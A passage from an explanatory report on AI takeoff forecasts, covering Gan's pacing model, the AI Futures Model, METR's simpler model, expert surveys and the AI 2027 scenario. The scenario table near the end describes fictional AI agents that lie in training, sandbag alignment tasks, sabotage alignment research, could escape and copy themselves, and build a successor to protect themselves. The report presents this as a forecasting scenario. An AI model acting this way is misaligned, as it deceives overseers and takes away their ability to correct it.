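The table of risks depends heavily on the borrowed numbers, but several of Gan's mathematical results depend only on the equations being roughly right. If safety research could be arbitrarily unproductive, no government could guarantee a ceiling below the final system's unprotected state hazard by a fixed date. Rules that fix shares of compute make the dates predictable but not the risk, while a ceiling on hazard does the reverse. If safety research achieves nothing, permanently giving capability research a smaller share raises the total risk.

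Gan gets the same minimum productivity of 0.57 when he replaces the 75% full-speed risk with 25%, 10% or 5%, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If takeoff at full speed takes 36 months instead of 18, the minimum falls only to 0.50, although learning first then deprives customers of 43% of five years' services.

The minimum time is much more sensitive to the productivity of safety research than to the hazard. If the final system is twice as dangerous as Gan assumes, the company needs to halve the hazard once more, which takes 2.9 months. If safety research is half as productive, the company needs another 17 months.

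Gan's own assumption about compute matters even more. A company using all of its compute could meet the ceiling in about 4.5 months if the part of safety research that uses compute grew in direct proportion to it, but would need 47 months if extra compute didn't help at all. The studies of automated alignment research suggest that extra agents help with quick experiments but can't shorten slow ones, so the time needed depends on which kind of experiment the remaining safety work requires.

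### Three assumptions to test

Gan's main scenario assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as systems improve. If half of that value is lost between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI, the plan to learn first keeps both promises only if productivity is at least 1.07. Gan's fitted value is lower, so the plan would fail in his scenario. The alignment methods described in the previous section have worked on somewhat larger or stronger models, but nobody has tested them across a gap this wide.

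The government in the model also knows how the productivity of safety research changes as AI improves, and is unsure only of its overall level. In the main scenario, this productivity stays constant, which makes early research the most valuable. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risks are highest and smarter AI can do more of the safety work.

Gan tests this by letting productivity triple during takeoff. For a 12-month pause, starting immediately is still best. If half the knowledge is also lost, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. A government that wrongly expected smarter AI to help could lose more than that by waiting, since a pause that comes too late increases the risk.

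The ceiling requires someone to assess the hazard, and a year without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the assessment was right. If a company's true hazard is 1.6% a month, it has about an 83% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe. If the true hazard is three times higher, the chance is still 56%.

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk in principle because a cap would reward companies for making AI safer as well as for going slower. But it warns that companies would press assessors to report low risks, and that a government could use these subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. It notes that METR's existing risk report contains no probability estimates. Auditors could more easily check how a company divides its compute, though it is hard to tell safety research from capability research.

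### Other models of speed and risk

Other economists disagree about whether slowing down is safer, partly because they mean different things by "slowing down". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) studies technological progress in general and finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Halting progress isn't safe if dangerous technologies already exist. Progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety.

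A general slowdown would delay those benefits. The more successful policies in Gan's model slow only capability research while safety research continues, so both conclusions can be true. If safety research achieves nothing, a permanently slower pace raises the risk in his model, which brings it closer to theirs.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that general acceleration typically raises total risk only if policy fails in an extreme way or the acceleration is itself dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper, quotes a more precise condition: faster growth makes the transition to new technology riskier if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. For example, if the monthly hazard rises with the square of the speed, doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous but halves the number of months,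 so the step hazard doubles. There is then a best speed, which is above zero if there is any state risk.

This condition would strengthen the case for slowing down steadily and weaken the case for a pause followed by a rush. In Gan's model, a step has the same hazard however fast it is taken, so his estimates could be too favourable to pauses that let compute accumulate.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study what a government should do when a company knows more about a technology than the government does and cares less about harm to others. The company learns about the technology both by scaling it up, which it can't undo, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result. This policy caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Among policies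 with this guarantee, it is the only one the government would always have reason to stick to, provided the number of technology levels is finite.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result supports having the power to slow development and using it when the evidence is bad. A government that could measure the productivity of safety research early in takeoff would have good reason to adjust its limit in this way. The result doesn't show that slower development is always safer, because they don't calculate the total risk of catastrophe. In an extension, waiting also gives society time to fix the technology's harms, which get harder to fix at larger scale.

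The company in Gan's main model follows whatever rule the government sets. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the danger also depends on market structure, resources and institutions, because these affect how competitors divide their effort between speed and safety. Gan covers the race between companies in a separate paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Until a government can verify that companies are doing real safety research, his main model's estimates for each pacing option are probably too optimistic.

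## Aggregate takeoff forecasts and the inputs that move them

In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure that the AI Futures Project offered only as an example. An aggregate forecast gives a probability distribution instead of a single number. Forecasters produce the distribution by running a model many times with different inputs or by surveying many people.

To run a simulation, the forecaster gives each uncertain input a distribution, such as a 90% chance that it lies between two values. A computer draws one value for every input, runs the equations forward and records when each milestone arrives. It repeats this thousands of times with new draws. The median for a milestone is the date by which half of the runs have reached it, and the 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth have.

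Here are five made-up runs:

| Run | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| 3 | 2029 | 2031 | 2 years |
| 4 | 2031 | 2041 | 10 years |
| 5 | 2035 | 2038 | 3 years |

The median dates are 2029 and 2033, four years apart, but the median takeoff lasts three years. Takeoff length is the gap between the two dates within each run, so subtracting one published median date from the other does not give the median length.

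### The 2023 starting point

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) set the pattern for later models. Davidson used the human brain to estimate how much training compute AI would need to do all cognitive tasks. In his model, software and hardware research are divided into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute rises. He used a version of the growth law to calculate how much the extra research effort would improve algorithms. He defined takeoff as the period between AI being able to do 20% of tasks and being able to do all of them.

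In Davidson's framework, the compute needed for full automation largely determines when takeoff happens, and the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation largely determines how long it lasts. Davidson estimated a roughly 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years.

His settings put artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and that newer data moves the same model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Inputs that people could check within three years therefore moved the forecast by about ten years.

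### Three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own model in December 2025. It uses a trend in benchmarks instead of the comparison with the brain, and treats coding and research taste as separate skills.

**Automating coding.** The model extends the trend in METR's time horizons to the horizon the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need, which gives the effective compute required for that milestone. Until then, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. As in Tadepalli's model, the tasks are complements.

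Coding labour and experimental compute together determine how many experiments a company can run:

Q = [αX^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Q is experiment throughput, X is experimental compute, L is coding labour and α sets the relative weight of X and L. The exponent of 0.5 reflects the difficulty of working in parallel, so four times as many coders count as only twice as much labour. The median value of ρ is −0.155, which implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, so fixed compute caps the speed-up from extra coding labour. The model's 90% interval for that cap is 2-fold to 201-fold.

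**Automating research taste.** The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. Two more equations describe how taste affects progress:

E = T × Q

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E

As before, E is research effort and A is algorithmic efficiency. T is the company's average research taste, measured by how much its researchers get out of each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7. AI's taste rises on this scale by the same number of standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Average taste rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, then faster once the company relies on AI for most decisions.

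In the third stage, AI does all of the research. Limited compute constrains experiments, so further gains in coding matter less and less, and research taste drives most of the acceleration. To estimate when top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence will arrive, the model also converts research skill into general ability, though the AI Futures Project calls this conversion very rough. Some runs reach superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after more compute becomes available.

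### Acceleration through taste alone

Suppose that coding labour and compute stop growing once AI does all of the research. If each 1% rise in efficiency improves taste by m%, research effort grows in proportion to A^m, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c A^(1+m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β. The ratio m/β plays the same role as r in the growth law, but it includes only the effect of better taste and excludes growth in the number of AI researchers.

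With the model's median inputs, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so the ratio is about 0.79. The model expresses the result through b, the time each doubling of taste takes relative to the one before:

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

This gives about 1.2, so each doubling of taste, and therefore of the progress multiplier, takes roughly 20% longer than the last. Algorithmic efficiency must rise about 16-fold for taste to double once.

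So taste alone does not sustain an acceleration at the median inputs. But those inputs are close enough to the threshold that 38% of the simulations using inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, do accelerate.

The forecasters disagree about taste enough to fall on different sides of the threshold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model's August revision, gives new estimates by Lifland and his colleagues Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. The last two columns of the table below are new calculations, which assume that Lifland's earlier estimates match the median inputs above, that m scales with both estimates and that β is 0.315 for everyone.

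| Forecaster | Speed at which AI's taste improves | Best researcher's taste, compared with the median | m | Length of each doubling of taste, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 times | 0.25 | 121% |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 times | 0.29 | 107% |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 times | 0.36 | 92% |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 times | 0.38 | 89% |

There is little evidence to decide between them. Lifland raised his estimates because of a test of research taste by P-Zero Research, and Halstead partly based his on the same test, which was still unpublished in August. In its preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

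Nobody can test the scale beyond the human range either. If it held there, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get about 45 times as much from each experiment. The model caps taste, though, so its runs eventually fall below this curve.

### Why the forecasters overrule their model

With Lifland's December inputs, the median run takes five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median forecast is about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about 1.5.

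The probabilities that the AI Futures Project published are consistent with both of Lifland's medians:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |

Many of the model's runs that don't accelerate through taste alone still reach superintelligence, mainly because compute keeps growing. Lifland expects compute to grow faster than it does in the model, which leaves out how AI could help design and make chips and run the wider economy. These effects take time, so he changes the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. He also expects companies with plenty of AI labour to choose research that needs less compute.

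He adjusted the start of takeoff in the opposite direction, moving the median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. He thought an earlier model had proved too optimistic, so he expected this one to contain mistakes too. He also thought a shortage of data might slow progress.

Kokotajlo also put the start a year later than the model does and gave faster takeoffs more probability. He trusts the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more than evidence about the values of the inputs.

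These reasons are plausible, but the adjustment cuts Lifland's median takeoff estimate by more than half, so the two-year figure depends at least as much on judgment as on the simulation.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved earlier, by about a year and a half.

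Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the 80% horizon grew exponentially at a steady rate from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes, the faster doubling would bring the Automated Coder forward by about 18 months, and the lower requirement would bring it forward by another six.

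By August, the forecasters wanted to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two ways to locate the milestone and took a weighted mixture of all three. One extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. They give the most weight to the other, which extrapolates coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

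The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, where an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table repeats the calculation with other published estimates of uplift.

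| Present coding uplift | Source | Months to an uplift of 20, doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | 44 | 31 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 15 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 | 9 |

The required uplift matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. But the method replaces uncertainty about the requirement with uncertainty about present uplift, and the highest and lowest estimates of present uplift lead to forecasts more than two and a half years apart. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to join the study, while Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains. The doubling time may be more reliable than the level of uplift, since a steady bias would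 affect every survey in a similar way.

The August version of the simulation also added one of the clearest limits on takeoff speed, the time needed to train a model before it can benefit from new algorithms. This made very fast takeoffs less likely.

The forecasts changed most in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called an acceleration of this size very unexpected. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher sooner than his colleagues did, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all of the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress.

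They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion. METR's estimate of the speed-up was also uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure were near 1.3, there would be much less reason to move the date.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically. He also thinks forecasters should have made this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace.

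### A model with eight inputs

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tested how much of the AI Futures Model's detail is necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* reduces its 33 parameters to eight. In the notation used above, the main equations are:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × A))^v)

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly it learns to do the others. The exponents α and ζ measure the returns to labour and compute.

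People work only on tasks that AI can't do. When AI can do 99% of them, the whole staff works on the remaining 1%, so each of those tasks gets 100 times as much human labour as it would without AI. But α is only about 0.1 to 0.35 in the simulations, so this makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times faster.

Kwa assumes that better algorithms raised efficiency fivefold a year in January 2026, when AI could do 25% to 50% of research tasks. Most of his simulations then lead to large changes by 2035:

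| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Median date for more than 99% automation of AI research | Late 2032 (mid-2032 elsewhere in the note) |
| Rise in algorithmic efficiency by 2035 | 1,000-fold to 10 million-fold (100 million-fold elsewhere) |
| Rise in research output by 2035 | 300-fold to 3,000-fold |

Much of the extra output comes from hardware. By a rough calculation from the model's assumptions, compute grows about 900-fold between 2026 and 2035. This alone would raise research output between 35- and 420-fold, depending on the returns to compute.

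Kwa's model deliberately leaves out several things that could speed up progress. AI never automates all of the research, extra work on automated tasks can't make up for scarce human work, and research taste is not a separate skill. The model also omits time horizons and feedback from the wider economy. One simplification could instead make the modelled progress faster, because labour and compute can replace each other slightly more easily than in the AI Futures Model.

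Because the model leaves out superhuman taste, it can forecast when automation arrives but not how fast AI would improve afterwards. If superhuman taste made research far more efficient, takeoff could be much faster than these figures suggest.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His evidence doesn't support a claim this strong. He built his model in about 15 hours, using educated guesses drawn partly from other forecasters' models, and it uses the same growth law as the AI Futures Model. If that law fails when research speeds up greatly, both forecasts will be wrong. He also can't test the model on the past, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

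### What experts expect of the acceleration

Researchers usually survey people about when AI will reach some level of ability, which reveals little about how fast it will improve afterwards. METR asked about acceleration directly in a pilot survey in August 2025. Experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, which would fit about three years of progress into one. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave an 8% chance.

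METR's November estimate for Anthropic is halfway between the historical rate and three times that rate, with a threefold speed-up at the top of its range. The estimate covers only one company and only benchmark scores, so it doesn't settle the survey question, but 8% now looks low.

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences about an intelligence explosion since 2016. Respondents rate the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About half of those who answered in 2023 gave the argument roughly even or better odds of being right. The question covers technology in general, so someone could expect a software intelligence explosion and still reject the argument because factories and laboratories would take longer to speed up.

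Wording strongly affects the results of such surveys. The AI Futures Project notes that the median date for AGI in a 2023 survey of AI academics was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also changed greatly depending on whether researchers asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability. A forecast of takeoff length needs consistent answers about two milestones, so it is probably even more sensitive to wording.

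Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, has asked how much time will pass between a "weakly general" AI and a superintelligent one. An AI can count as weakly general by passing a short list of tests, even if it can't replace a company's coding staff. The Metaculus period therefore probably starts earlier than takeoff in the AI Futures Model, and the two lengths are not comparable.

### Which inputs matter most

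| Model | Largest effect on when takeoff starts | Largest effect on how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 framework | Compute needed for full automation | Gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation |
| AI Futures Model, using time horizons | Whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier | How quickly AI's research taste improves |
| AI Futures Model, using coding uplift | Present uplift and its doubling time | How quickly AI's research taste improves |
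| METR's simpler model | β and the speed of automation | Not modelled |
| Forethought's model | Not modelled, since it starts at full automation | Initial jump in pace, r and the room left for improvement |

The forecast start of takeoff can be extremely sensitive to how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. Kwa found that changing this assumption could move the Automated Coder in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Kokotajlo calculated in December that plain exponential growth would delay his forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Exponential growth with a four-month doubling time would put it in 2030.

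In Kwa's own model, the speed of automation matters because AI may need far more effective compute to do the last tasks than to do the first half. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute at the fast end of his range and about 240 million times as much at the slow end. A high β also delays automation, but the median is still 2034 with β at 0.9. It moves beyond 2036 only if both inputs are unfavourable.

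How long takeoff lasts depends on a different set of inputs. In the AI Futures Model, the speed at which taste improves matters most, but several others can stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years:

- how much progress researchers lose with a tenth of the experimental compute
- how fast algorithms were improving in 2024
- how much better the best researchers are than the median one
- how good the Automated Coder's taste is when it arrives
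- how far beyond the best human researcher AI has to go before it beats experts in other fields

The date when the Automated Coder arrives also affects how long takeoff lasts. In one test of the model, making the horizon grow exponentially delayed the Automated Coder to about 2040 and lengthened takeoff from 2.7 years to a little over four. The most likely reason is that compute grows more slowly by then, so there is less new hardware to help a weak feedback loop.

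Forecasters can therefore learn more from benchmarks and surveys of coding uplift about when takeoff starts than about how long it lasts. To narrow their forecasts of its length, they need to know how research taste improves from one model to the next and how much an improvement in taste helps when compute is scarce. At the start of 2026, Kwa and a METR colleague were planning experiments on taste.

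### What a percentile range leaves out

A simulation varies the inputs but keeps the equations fixed, so the 10th and 90th percentiles show how uncertain the result would be if the equations were right.

The AI Futures Project showed how much this matters when it changed its own equations. In December 2025, it compared its new model with one from that April. With Lifland's median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one predicted it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding, partly because the old model had overlooked that ideas get harder to find. The old model also contained a bug. Adding experimental compute accounted for another year, and new estimates of the inputs for the rest.

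The old model was missing a term, and none of its percentiles could reflect that omission. Yet the better model did not stay closer to the forecasters' later views, because by November 2026 they expected an even more demanding milestone in 2027.

Halstead tries to allow for missing terms by adjusting the results. In August, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to represent AI's help with hardware. A quarter of his runs therefore reach top-expert-dominating AI within two years, whatever the equations give. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case some unknown step can't go faster, and cut the probability that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. These adjustments make his forecasts better reflect how uncertain he is, but he guessed their sizes.

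A forecast's percentiles also depend on whether the errors in its inputs are correlated. Suppose a forecast multiplies three inputs, each with a 90% range from half to double its central value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the forecast's 90% range is about 0.3 to 3.3 times its central value. If all three inputs are always wrong in the same direction and by the same factor, the range is one eighth to eight times the central value.

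METR's simpler model samples its basic inputs independently, whereas the AI Futures Model correlates some of them, including how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. As a result, takeoff tends to be faster in runs where it starts early. Each doubling of research taste takes less than about 70% as long as the one before in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reach the superhuman coder in 2027.

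Kokotajlo isn't sure the model is right to assume that a late start means a slow takeoff. If takeoff starts late, companies will have much more compute when AI crosses the threshold, and the methods that first cross it may waste a lot of that compute. AI could then improve very quickly by making those methods more efficient.

Agreement between methods can hide the same problem. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had chosen the inputs for all three without calculating the results, but the same intuition about the date could still have influenced each choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

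Finally, a distribution can leave out human decisions. Before August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had not settled whether their dates allowed for government intervention, and some explicitly assumed there would be none. Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Someone who thinks a long pause is likely should expect later dates than the published medians, even if they agree with every input.

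## A month-by-month scenario compared with aggregate forecasts

A scenario follows one dated path of events, so it has to specify what companies and governments do along the way. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the events one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text.

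The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain's models are named Agent-0 through Agent-5. In October 2027 the story splits into a race ending, in which OpenBrain continues at almost full speed, and an ending in which it slows down. The table follows the race ending.

| Date | Capability | Progress multiplier | Alignment events and human decisions |
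|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up coding | 1.5 | Agent-1 often tells people what they want to hear |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 | Tests suggest Agent-2 could escape and copy itself, and OpenBrain doesn't release it |
| February | | | China steals Agent-2 |
| March | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | Agent-3 no longer has to write its reasoning down as text |
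| April | | | Agent-3 lies less often in training, or has got better at lying |
| June | AI does most of the research | 10 | Researchers work around the clock to keep up |
| August | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | The White House plans for a rogue AI and for seizing rival companies' data centres |
| September | Agent-4 | 50 | Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research |
| October | | | A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
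| November | Agent-5, a superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | Agent-4 has designed Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 |
| December | Superintelligence | 2,000 | Senior officials start to rely on Agent-5's advice |

The last two multipliers come from the forecast behind the scenario, which also gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of 5 instead of 4.

In the scenario, alignment gets worse as capability rises. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned but doesn't plot against OpenBrain, while Agent-4 does. Training mainly rewards success at difficult tasks, and the company can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using some of its ability to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks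 about deception when its work gives it no reason to.

### How the supplement turns research time into dates

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published separately, presents the calculations behind the scenario. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. It estimates how long people would take to reach each later milestone without AI help, and how much AI would speed them up.

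| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Human-only time to the next milestone | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 19 years | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 95 years | 250 |
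| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | | 2,000 |

The multiplier rises exponentially as AI crosses each gap. If people would need Y years, and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the calendar time is:

T = Y × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

For the first gap, Y is 4, m₁ is 5 and m₂ is 25, so T is about 0.4 years, or just under five months. The 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher lowers the median to about 0.3 years. The second gap also takes about 0.3 years and the third about 0.16. Together, the three gaps cover more than a century of human research in less than a year.

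The 19 years for the second gap come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match the best. Total research therefore grows by 50%, from 10 to 15 years. The next gap is twice as large, so total research has to grow by 50% two more times, from 15 to about 34 years, which takes 19 years. The same formula would give about two years for the next gap if the step from median to best took one year instead of five, and almost 400 if it took 25. Uncertainty about the first gap therefore produces far more uncertainty about the second, which is why the forecast has such a long tail.

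These assumptions imply that each doubling of total research doubles AI's research ability about four times. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare this with Davidson's r, which he then estimated at 1.2. They think a higher value is reasonable because most measurements of r track how little compute new algorithms need to match old systems. Those measurements miss abilities that the old algorithms might never have reached with any amount of compute. The objection is fair, but it doesn't establish a value of 4, which is more than twice the highest central estimate that Ho and Whitfill obtained from data.

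The multipliers also rest on thin evidence. To get 25 for the superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with researchers working 30 times faster. They guessed that the gain would fall to sevenfold because each researcher would have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thought. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then reduced the result because copies of one model share blind spots. This gave 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139. The factor of 2.5 came partly from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Another method, which multiplied separate speed-ups, gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

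The published intervals leave out uncertainty in the multipliers. If the researcher's multiplier were 8, and the later ones fell in proportion, the three gaps would take about 25 months in total, using the central estimates of human-only time. With a multiplier of 139, they would take about four months, compared with ten in the original calculation. Growth in compute, which Kokotajlo and Lifland also left out, would shorten all of these times.

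Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave median estimates of about half a year for the first gap and a year for the second, both longer than the authors' figures. But the slow end of the forecasters' range for the second gap was 2.1 years, while the authors' interval extends to 56 years.

### Why the scenario comes earlier than the medians

When *AI 2027* appeared, 2027 was its authors' most likely single year for the start of takeoff, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. These two statements are consistent, as a made-up forecast shows:

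| Superhuman coder arrives | Probability | Probability by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 25% |
| 2028 | 20% | 45% |
| 2029 | 15% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 20% | 80% |
| 2035 or later | 20% | 100% |

The most likely year for the milestone is 2027, but the median is in 2029 because technical obstacles could delay it by decades, while it can't arrive before today. An author who has to choose one year can reasonably choose 2027, even though this forecast puts a 75% probability on it being wrong.

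Estimates of takeoff length have a similar problem, because the medians of the stages don't add up to the median of the total. Suppose takeoff has two independent stages, and each lasts 1, 4 or 30 months with equal probability. The table gives the total length for every combination.

| | Second stage: 1 month | Second stage: 4 months | Second stage: 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage: 1 month** | 2 | 5 | 31 |
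| **First stage: 4 months** | 5 | 8 | 34 |
| **First stage: 30 months** | 31 | 34 | 60 |

The median total is 31 months, because five of the nine totals are 31 or more, even though each stage has a median of only 4 months. Each stage has a one-in-three chance of a long delay, but the chance of a long delay in at least one of them is five in nine. If both stages always took the same time, the only totals would be 2, 8 and 60, and the median total would be 8, the sum of the two medians. The gap between the median total and the sum of the medians therefore depends on how closely the stages are linked.

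The same thing happens in the supplement. Its median stage lengths of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years add up to about nine months. Nine months from March 2027 is December 2027, the scenario's date for superintelligence. The median over whole runs is four months later, in April 2028. The match with the scenario's date may be partly a coincidence, because Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their forecasts after settling the scenario's dates. But a scenario that gives every stage its typical length will usually finish before the median run, because it contains no unusually long delay.

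The supplement's medians are also conditional on a superhuman coder arriving early, in March 2027, which none of the authors thought more likely than not. They are therefore not unconditional forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive.

### Why an average looks gradual

Averaging many runs can hide how abrupt each one is. The three made-up paths below differ only in their starting dates, and each takes two years to get from the Automated Coder (scored as 0) to superintelligence (scored as 100).

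| Start of year | Early path | Middle path | Late path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2028 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| 2029 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| 2030 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2031 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| 2032 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 83 |
| 2033 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every path gains 50 points a year for two years once it starts. The average of the paths gains only about 17 points a year and takes six years to rise by the same amount, so it looks like none of them. A government that planned around the average would expect six years of steady change, but it would get an unknown wait followed by two years of rapid change.

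The median at each date happens to avoid the problem here because it follows the middle path exactly. When runs vary more, the median curve can also combine the starts of some runs with the ends of others. It is better to present a simulation by showing several complete runs, or by reporting the distribution of takeoff length separately from the starting date, as the AI Futures Project did for its later model.

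### What a scenario adds

A scenario can show how events constrain one another. In *AI 2027*, a Chinese theft in February keeps DeepCent within a few months of OpenBrain. By October, DeepCent is only two months behind, which is the main argument against taking Agent-4 out of use. The committee might have voted differently with a two-year lead. A simulation that produces only milestone dates can't show these constraints.

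The order of events also matters. OpenBrain adopts a faster way for models to reason in March and tries to align the resulting system in April. If it had developed better ways to inspect models first, the same capability curve would have been less dangerous. AI 2027 says its story would be much more optimistic if the AI systems that automate research still reasoned mostly in readable English. GPT-6 Astra's looped design, described earlier, is at least a partial move away from readable reasoning, and it arrived roughly six months before the scenario's date.

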